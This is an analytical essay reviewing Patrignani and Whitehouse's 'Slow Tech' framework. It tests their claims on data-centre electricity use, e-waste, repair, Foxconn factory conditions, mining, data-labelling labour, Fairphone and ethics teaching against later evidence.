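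Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Their consumption rose by 17 per cent in 2025, while world demand rose by about 3 per cent, the IEA reports in *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Their share in 2025 was therefore roughly 1.7 per cent. The research firm BloombergNEF estimates it at 1.9 per cent, as City AM reported in *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050*. On either estimate, the forecast for data centres was more than ten times too high.

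The comparison is rougher for the industry as a whole, because these figures leave out phones, home computers and telecommunications networks. Data centres accounted for 23 per cent of ICT's emissions in the industry's 2012 estimate. If data centres had the same share of ICT's electricity use today, ICT would use about 7 per cent of the world's electricity. That is probably too high, since data centres have grown quickly, but it is still far below 20 per cent. Even Andrae's 3,000 TWh would have been about a tenth of world consumption in 2025.

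Patrignani's other figures for data centres range from much too high to fairly close:

| Where the figure appeared | Figure | IEA figure |
|---|---|---|
| Patrignani, 2017 article | 416 TWh in 2016 | 415 TWh in 2024 |
| Patrignani and Whitehouse, 2019 article | 20% of world electricity in 2025 | About 1.7% (calculated from IEA data) |
| Patrignani, 2025 lecture | 536 TWh in 2025 | 485 TWh |
| Patrignani, 2025 lecture | 1,065 TWh in 2030 | 950 TWh |

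The numbers Patrignani showed in the lecture are 10 to 12 per cent above the IEA's, a modest difference for projections of this kind.

Forecasts like the one from 2019 have been made before. *Data Centre Energy Use Critical Review of Models and Results* (2025), from IEA 4E, an international programme on efficient equipment, discusses the "one fifth" forecast under the heading of learning from the past, alongside a late-1990s scare known as "Dig more coal, PCs are coming". The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey warns regulators against repeating "amazing factoids" before analysing them (Koomey, *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*).

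The case for clean ICT still holds despite the error, because it does not depend on ICT being the world's largest user of electricity. Data centres' electricity consumption grew by 12 per cent a year in the five years to 2024. At that rate it doubles in about six years, close to the five years that Patrignani and Whitehouse gave in 2013 and 2015. The forecast also has no bearing on the environmental harm from making a device or disposing of it.

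The smaller share weakens any claim that ICT should come first in climate policy. In *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*, Carbon Brief puts data centres at 0.5 per cent of the world's CO2 emissions. Global electricity demand grew by roughly 800 TWh in 2025, and data centres accounted for only 70 TWh of that. Their effect can be much larger locally, as in the United States, where they accounted for about half of that year's growth in demand.

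### Disposal: where old computers go

Discarded electronics contain hazardous substances such as lead, mercury, cadmium and chromium. Patrignani and Whitehouse wrote in 2015 that an estimated 80 per cent of all ICT waste was going to Asia in the early 2000s, because recycling cost ten times as much in the United States as in China. Their source, *Exporting Harm*, a 2002 report by campaign groups, estimated that between 50 and 80 per cent of the e-waste collected for recycling in the western United States went abroad. Patrignani and Whitehouse applied the top of that range to the whole world, including waste that nobody collected.

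Their second figure has a similar problem. They described Agbogbloshie, a scrapyard in Accra, Ghana, as a mountain of mainly Western devices that grew by about 215,000 tons a year, and Patrignani repeated this in 2017. The figure comes from a 2013 report on polluted places by the Blacksmith Institute and Green Cross Switzerland, where it refers to the second-hand electronics that the whole of Ghana imported each year, about half of which were usable immediately or after repair. Treating all these imports as waste overlooks a large trade in used computers, which gives devices the longer life that clean ICT is meant to encourage.

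The *Global E-waste Monitor* of 2024, a United Nations report, estimates that the world produced 62 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022, including fridges and washing machines as well as computers. About 5 million tonnes, or 8 per cent, crossed a border. The 80 per cent figure is therefore no guide to the present, but Patrignani and Whitehouse were right that the waste is growing and that much of it goes to unknown places. The total was about 42 million tonnes in 2014, and only 22 per cent of the 2022 waste was recorded as properly collected and recycled.

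### Longer life, repair and recycling

Patrignani and Whitehouse propose three remedies for e-waste. The first is to recycle materials such as gold, which they say costs about as much to extract from old computers as from a mine. The second is to design devices that people can repair, with replaceable modules, full descriptions of the components and open interfaces, so that anyone can make a part that fits. The third, and most ambitious, is "cradle-to-cradle" design, in which every material in an old product goes into a new one. In 2019 they added that governments should keep products off the market unless they are recyclable and repairable and come with a life-cycle assessment.

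The 2015 paper treats repair as part of "recyclable-by-design", but repair can save more than recycling does. Replacing a cracked screen keeps every working chip in the device, while melting down a chip recovers some metal but destroys the circuits. Williams and colleagues found that the copper and epoxy in a memory chip accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the energy used over its life. Nearly all the rest went into purifying materials, building the circuits and running the chip. Repair should therefore come first for phones and laptops. Replacement may be better for servers that run day and night in a data centre, because a more efficient server may save more electricity than it took to make.

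Recent European Union rules adopt part of this programme. Since June 2025, makers of phones and tablets sold in the EU have had to supply spare parts for seven years after they stop selling a model, and software updates for at least five. Batteries must keep 80 per cent of their capacity after 800 charges. A 2024 directive gave member states until 31 July 2026 to pass laws requiring manufacturers to repair certain products, including phones, tablets and servers, after the legal guarantee ends. The rules make repair easier but do not require the open interfaces that Patrignani and Whitehouse wanted.

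Repairable devices stay in use only if their owners want to keep them. Patrignani wrote in 2017 that in some countries half of all people replaced their mobile device every 12 months. In *Towards more responsibility in ICT*, a commentary published with the 2015 paper, Kathrin Otrel-Cass (2015) of Aalborg University in Denmark argued that solutions must consider the values, beliefs and norms behind people's behaviour. Otrel-Cass suggested studying these with a framework by the psychologist Paul Stern. Stern also wanted researchers to establish which actions make a real difference to the environment, so that people do not put their effort into the wrong ones.

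Patrignani and Whitehouse asked whether consumers could go on accumulating devices. Otrel-Cass answered with the economist Herman Daly's view that growth cannot be sustainable, because sustainability requires people to use fewer goods and services. This is stricter than calling for repairable phones, which do little good if their owners buy a second one anyway. Otrel-Cass did not apply Stern's framework to any group of buyers, and so did not show which values would persuade someone to keep a working phone for six years instead of one.

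## Fair: the people who make the machines, and who is asked to act

The idea of fair ICT has narrowed over time. In 2013 Patrignani and Whitehouse wanted it to serve everyone with a stake in the value chain, including users. In the 2015 roadmap they began with the "equitable use of ICT" before turning to employment. By 2019 their account of fair ICT was almost entirely about the working conditions of the people who produce electronic devices.

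The narrower version is much easier to test. An inspector can check whether a factory's staff worked more hours last month than the law allows, but people could argue for years over whether a product serves the interests of everyone it affects.

### The factories that assemble phones and tablets

The roadmap's main case is the Chinese factories that supply Apple, especially those of Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones and iPads. It cites *In China, human costs are built into an iPad*, a New York Times investigation by Duhigg and Barboza (2012), which opens with an explosion in May 2011 at a factory where workers polished thousands of iPad cases a day. Two people died immediately. Duhigg and Barboza also described excessive overtime, under-age workers, and a supplier that ordered staff to clean iPhone screens with a poisonous chemical, which injured 137 workers. An anonymous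 former Apple executive, quoted in Longreads' *The harsh working conditions inside factories that make products for Apple*, told the reporters that the company had known about abuses in some factories for four years. The executive believed suppliers "would change everything tomorrow" if Apple left them no choice.

In January 2012 Apple joined the Fair Labor Association, which checks factories against its own code of conduct. The association inspected three Foxconn factories with a total of 178,000 workers and published its final report in December 2013. Patrignani and Whitehouse offer this as an encouraging example in which a newspaper article starts a public discussion, an independent body inspects the factories, and the pressure may eventually change how companies make technology.

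The report they cite is less encouraging than that. According to Evertiq's *FLA gives Foxconn stamp of approval, but*, the association found that Foxconn had cut working hours significantly and was mostly keeping to a 60-hour week. But Chinese law allows only 36 hours of overtime a month, and Foxconn had missed its July 2013 deadline for complying. GoodElectronics, a campaign network, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Apple Fails to Deliver on Key Labor Rights Promises* give the association's figures for each factory:

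| Factory | Workers over the legal limit, first inspection (2012) | Workers over the legal limit, March to October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Longhua, Shenzhen | 77% | 67% |
| Guanlan, Shenzhen | 80% | 56% |
| Chengdu | About half | Almost none until June, then 78–84% |

The association nevertheless reported that the companies had completed 98.9 per cent of the actions it asked for. The Economic Policy Institute objected that this score counted any small step as much as obeying the law on working hours. It also gave full credit for putting more workers on union committees, although managers still held most of the seats. The final report did not mention the promised pay rises, the back pay for unpaid overtime or the study of a living wage, even though nearly two thirds of workers had told the association that their pay did not cover their basic needs. Both critics were campaigning for better conditions,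 but the overtime figures come from inspectors Apple chose.

The improvement in Chengdu does not seem to have lasted. China Labor Watch (2023), an advocacy group that sends undercover investigators into factories, alleged several illegal practices at Foxconn's factory there. It had earlier reported that more than 1,000 agency workers protested at the factory because they were owed three months of bonuses and hourly subsidies.

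For more recent evidence on the conditions of people who make smartphones, Patrignani and Whitehouse relied in 2019 on a 2018 China Labor Watch report, but it was about a Foxconn factory in Hengyang that supplied Amazon. A better source appeared in September 2019, too late for most of their work on the subject. Fortune (2019) reported that Apple and Foxconn had confirmed one of China Labor Watch's findings, that the world's largest iPhone factory, in Zhengzhou, employed too many "dispatch workers", temporary staff from labour agencies. They made up about half of the workforce, and the legal limit is 10 per cent.

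Six years later the share was still above half, according to China Labor Watch's *Apple's Dependence on China in Its Supply Chain* (2025). Its investigators took jobs at the Zhengzhou factory while it was preparing the iPhone 17, and interviewed 102 workers. They found no under-age workers, an improvement on 2019. But student workers earned only 12 yuan (about $1.70) an hour and often worked night shifts, and some needed the placement to graduate. New staff signed attendance sheets for two days of training that never took place, and supervisors gave them printed answers to copy in a safety test.

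The group classed overtime as "unchanged" since 2019, although its figures for the peak season had fallen from 100–130 hours a month to 76–84, with some workers still above 130. Even the lower range is more than twice the legal limit. Interviews with 102 people in a factory of 150,000 or more can show that a practice exists, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is. Apple responded by restating its commitment to ethical labour standards, according to Storyboard18's *Foxconn under fire as report alleges harsh conditions at iPhone 17 factories* (2025).

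The report also describes how the factory keeps temporary workers. Agencies offered no joining bonus in June 2025, 4,800 yuan in early July and up to 9,800 yuan in August. The highest bonus is more than four months of base pay, and workers who leave before completing 90 consecutive days get none of it. The resignation procedure is fairly easy, but few people on 2,100 yuan a month can afford to leave.

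Foxconn was hiring in much the same way in 2026. In August a recruiter at Zhengzhou offered 7,800 yuan to workers who completed three months, according to Global Times' *Foxconn launches urgent multi-city recruitment drive in China* (2026). In July, Mehrotra reported in *Apple's foldable could arrive on schedule as Foxconn hires temporary workers* (2026) that Foxconn was skipping medical exams to get people onto the production line faster. It had done the same in September 2025.

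The bonuses rise in the months when factories prepare for Apple's autumn launches, and overtime in Chengdu rose in those months too. This connects "fair" to "clean" more closely than the framework does, because the slower product cycles that Patrignani recommended for environmental reasons would also reduce the yearly rush for temporary labour. Slower cycles would not be enough, though. Ordinary workers at Zhengzhou depend on overtime to raise their pay from a little over 2,000 yuan to about 3,000, so shorter hours without higher base pay would make them poorer, an outcome Apple and Foxconn had promised in 2012 to prevent.

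### Mines and data labelling

The value chain begins well before the assembly line. Patrignani and Whitehouse wrote in 2015 that many devices contain minerals, such as cobalt, extracted through child labour, forced labour or slavery. They added that in the Congo, children often mine coltan, the ore of a metal used in small electronic components. Their source for the coltan claim was a thriller by the novelist Alberto Vázquez-Figueroa.

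In 2019 they went further and called child labour "the norm" in African mines that supply the industry, citing a 2004 public statement on the illegal exploitation of natural resources in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A statement about illegal exploitation in one country cannot establish how many mines across Africa use child labour. Child labour in small-scale Congolese mines is well documented, however, and a standard for fair ICT has to cover it.

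Mining is also harder to inspect than assembly. Apple can send staff to Zhengzhou, but smelters mix ore from many mines before the metal reaches a component maker. The roadmap covers this difficulty in general terms, warning that behind one company there are often others that treat their workers worse.

In the 2025 lecture, Patrignani extended the argument to people who make no hardware. AI systems that recognise images learn from examples that people have labelled. The lecture's main case was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers published in 2009. According to one slide, 49,000 workers from 150 countries, hired through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, sorted 14 million images into more than 20,000 categories at 50 images a minute. Another slide uses the term "Humans-As-A-Service" for such labour.

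The slide cites the 2009 paper that introduced ImageNet, but the collection then had only 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. It reached 14 million later. The speed also doesn't fit easily with the other numbers. At 50 images a minute, one pass through 14 million images takes about 4,700 hours, an average of less than six minutes for each of the 49,000 workers. The actual work took much longer, because several people checked each image and the researchers discarded many candidates.

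More importantly, none of these numbers shows whether the work was fair. Patrignani would need to say what the workers earned per hour and whether they could challenge a refusal to pay. The example is still a useful addition to the framework, because the 2019 definition refers to people who produce devices and would leave out labellers. The older definition includes them because it is based on the whole value chain.

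### Fairphone and the price of fairness

A small manufacturer might show that the standard is achievable even if the large ones fall short. Patrignani and Whitehouse named Fairphone, a Dutch social enterprise, as an early sign that fair trade was reaching electronics. Patrignani used it again as a case study in 2025, alongside the laptop maker Framework. Neither the roadmap nor the lecture gives figures for wages, materials or sales.

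Fairphone pays a bonus to factory workers to bring their wages closer to a living wage, and it buys some of its metals from sources with better working conditions. This shows that a company can improve parts of its supply chain and still sell a working phone, but the whole phone isn't necessarily fair, since a bonus at the assembly plant doesn't reach workers at the many firms that make the components. Fairphone also sold only roughly 100,000 phones a year in the early 2020s, in a world market of more than a billion.

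Price is one likely reason. Slow Food's version of "fair" includes prices that consumers can afford, but Patrignani and Whitehouse concede that many efforts towards clean ICT make the product more expensive. To address whether consumers would pay more, they cite a survey by the market research company Nielsen. The share of respondents who said they would pay more to buy from socially and environmentally responsible companies rose from 45 per cent in 2011 to 55 per cent in 2014.

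The survey is weak evidence that people will buy fairer computers. People can tell an interviewer they would pay more without having to do it, and saying so makes them look generous. The survey also covered products and services in general, so someone who pays a little extra for coffee could truthfully say yes and still refuse to pay €100 more for a phone. Sales figures would be a better test, and Fairphone's suggest that far fewer than 55 per cent of buyers pay extra for a fairer phone.

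Critics have accused Slow Food of elitism for similar reasons, because careful production tends to make food more expensive. The movement usually answers that cheap food harms farmers and the environment in ways its price doesn't reflect. Patrignani and Whitehouse make the same argument about electronics. It explains why low prices may be unjust, but it doesn't help a family that can't afford higher ones. A cook with little money can buy beans and cheap cuts of meat. The nearest equivalent in computing is to keep a device longer or buy one second-hand. A €600 phone that lasts six years costs €100 a year, less than a €300 phone that lasts two, but the buyer needs the €600 upfront.

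It is also not obvious that the buyer should pay. Foxconn has little room to raise wages by itself, with a profit margin of about 3 per cent according to China Labor Watch. Apple has far more, and the Economic Policy Institute argued that it could easily afford to keep its promises. A high price does not guarantee fair wages. Apple's first folding phone, which Foxconn assembles in China, starts at 15,999 yuan there (Zhang, 2026, *Apple's iPhone Duo exclusively assembled in C. China's Henan*), which is more than seven months of base pay for an ordinary worker at Zhengzhou at the 2025 rate.

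### Who is asked to act

The 2015 roadmap is the authors' most practical proposal. It begins with a map of the "stakeholders", everyone involved in an ICT system or affected by it, and then suggests what each group could do:

| Group | What the roadmap asks of it |
|---|---|
| Universities | Teach the social and ethical implications of computing, and participatory design |
| Computer professionals | Add Slow Tech to their code of ethics |
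| Hardware makers and other vendors | Design recyclable equipment, reduce its power use and check the whole supply chain |
| Cloud and other service providers | Use standard data formats so that customers can leave, run efficient data centres and disclose their sources of electricity |
| Countries that receive e-waste | Request and apply international rules on it |
| Policymakers | Use Slow Tech as an ethical guide when writing rules |
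| Users | Take part in developing ICT, and pay attention to its life cycle, power use and recycling |

The planet and future generations are on the list too, with today's families acting on their behalf.

Patrignani and Whitehouse's roadmap leaves out two groups. They excluded commercial shareholders deliberately, yet they later attribute some of the industry's short-termism to shareholders. A plan to change a company's behaviour has to deal with the people who can replace its directors. The roadmap also has no heading for factory workers, miners or their trade unions, which is stranger because fair ICT exists for their benefit. Patrignani and Whitehouse ask vendors to check on workers and users to care about them, but give the workers themselves no role.

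In good ICT, users share in the design because they know things about their own needs that an engineer doesn't. Workers know their factory at least as well as users know their needs. Those at Zhengzhou knew that the training sheets were false, which an auditor could not have learned from reading them. China Labor Watch found that the union there did little beyond organising holiday activities, and recommended independent channels for complaints. A participatory version of "fair" would start from a recommendation like this.

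### A checklist that nobody has finished

The roadmap also proposes a checklist for assessing a whole value chain. For clean and fair ICT, it would cover:

- the sources of the raw materials in circuits
- how manufacturers make microprocessors
- working conditions at hardware suppliers
- software developers' contracts
- the methods used to develop applications
- the power consumption of data centres
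- where devices end up as waste

Patrignani and Whitehouse hoped that the answers would lead to guidelines, then a standard, then a certificate. If enough buyers looked for the certificate, even the largest companies might disclose more about their suppliers. They wrote that work on the checklist "has not yet taken place", and they do not seem to have completed it since. Their 2019 article ends with "just three simple questions" about whether a technology is good, clean and fair, and the 2025 lecture uses case studies.

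Patrignani and Whitehouse had reservations about such a tool from the start. In 2013 they accepted that Slow Tech might become a standard or a brand, but warned against treating it as a "pure, formal checklist". Using a list is consistent with that warning, because people can use it to remember what to ask without letting it determine the answer. Certification is harder to reconcile with the warning, since someone eventually has to decide whether a product passes.

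At Foxconn's factories in Shenzhen, most workers exceeded the legal overtime limit even as the companies completed almost all the actions on the Fair Labor Association's list. A certificate could avoid this problem by making some requirements compulsory, so that a company with illegal working hours fails however well it scores on everything else. Patrignani's thesis, *Teaching Computer Ethics*, suggests this approach by describing good, clean and fair as a "triple condition". At Foxconn in Zhengzhou, the paperwork recorded training that had not happened. Preventing this requires inspectors who talk to workers away from their managers.

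### Companies, engineers and students

Vendors have the most power of any group in the roadmap. Patrignani and Whitehouse addressed them in another 2015 article, on computer ethics and business ethics. Many technology companies have a strategy for corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary commitments to society and the environment. Patrignani and Whitehouse suggested that Slow Tech could connect these commitments to the ethics of the companies' products. A company that gives to charity, for example, would also have to ask who assembles its servers. They used three companies as case studies to illustrate the challenges, and concluded that applying the idea in business needed further study.

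This approach is weak because its commitments are voluntary. Apple had a code of conduct for suppliers, joined an inspection scheme and set a date for obeying Chinese labour law, but the date passed without compliance. An enforceable penalty, or a contract that made Apple pay for the extra staff needed to keep hours legal, might have changed that, whereas better principles would not have.

Patrignani has focused more on engineers. *On the Difficult Task of Teaching Computer Ethics to Engineers* (Patrignani and Kavathatzopoulos, 2017) treats computer professionals as the starting point of the network of stakeholders. In the thesis he completed at Uppsala University in 2020, Patrignani develops this into a teaching method. Students map everyone involved in a technology, then ask the three questions about it. He reasons that engineers make the basic design choices, so their ethical training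 affects everything that follows.

This is more convincing for "good" and "clean" than for "fair". A software engineer can add an off switch or reduce a program's energy use, but has no say over wages in Zhengzhou. Hardware and production engineers have more influence. A chemical used to clean iPhone screens injured 137 people, and an engineer who asked who would be breathing it could have chosen another.

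The evidence that the method changes students is weak. *Teaching Computer Ethics* draws on Patrignani's own teaching at the Politecnico di Torino and calls the results "interesting", but this is his judgement of his own course. A stronger test would compare students before and after the course, ideally alongside a group who had not taken it. Even that would not show how the students act when they face deadlines at work.

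Other people have taken up the framework only on a small scale. A lecturer at the Politecnico di Milano has put the 2013 paper on the website of a computer ethics course. The PhilArchive record for the 2014 article lists six works that cite it, two of them by Patrignani and Whitehouse. Such records miss many citations, so the true number is probably higher. Slow Tech has so far found its audience mainly among people who teach and write about computer ethics, whereas Slow Food had farmers and cooks who could put "good, clean and fair" into practice and sell the result.
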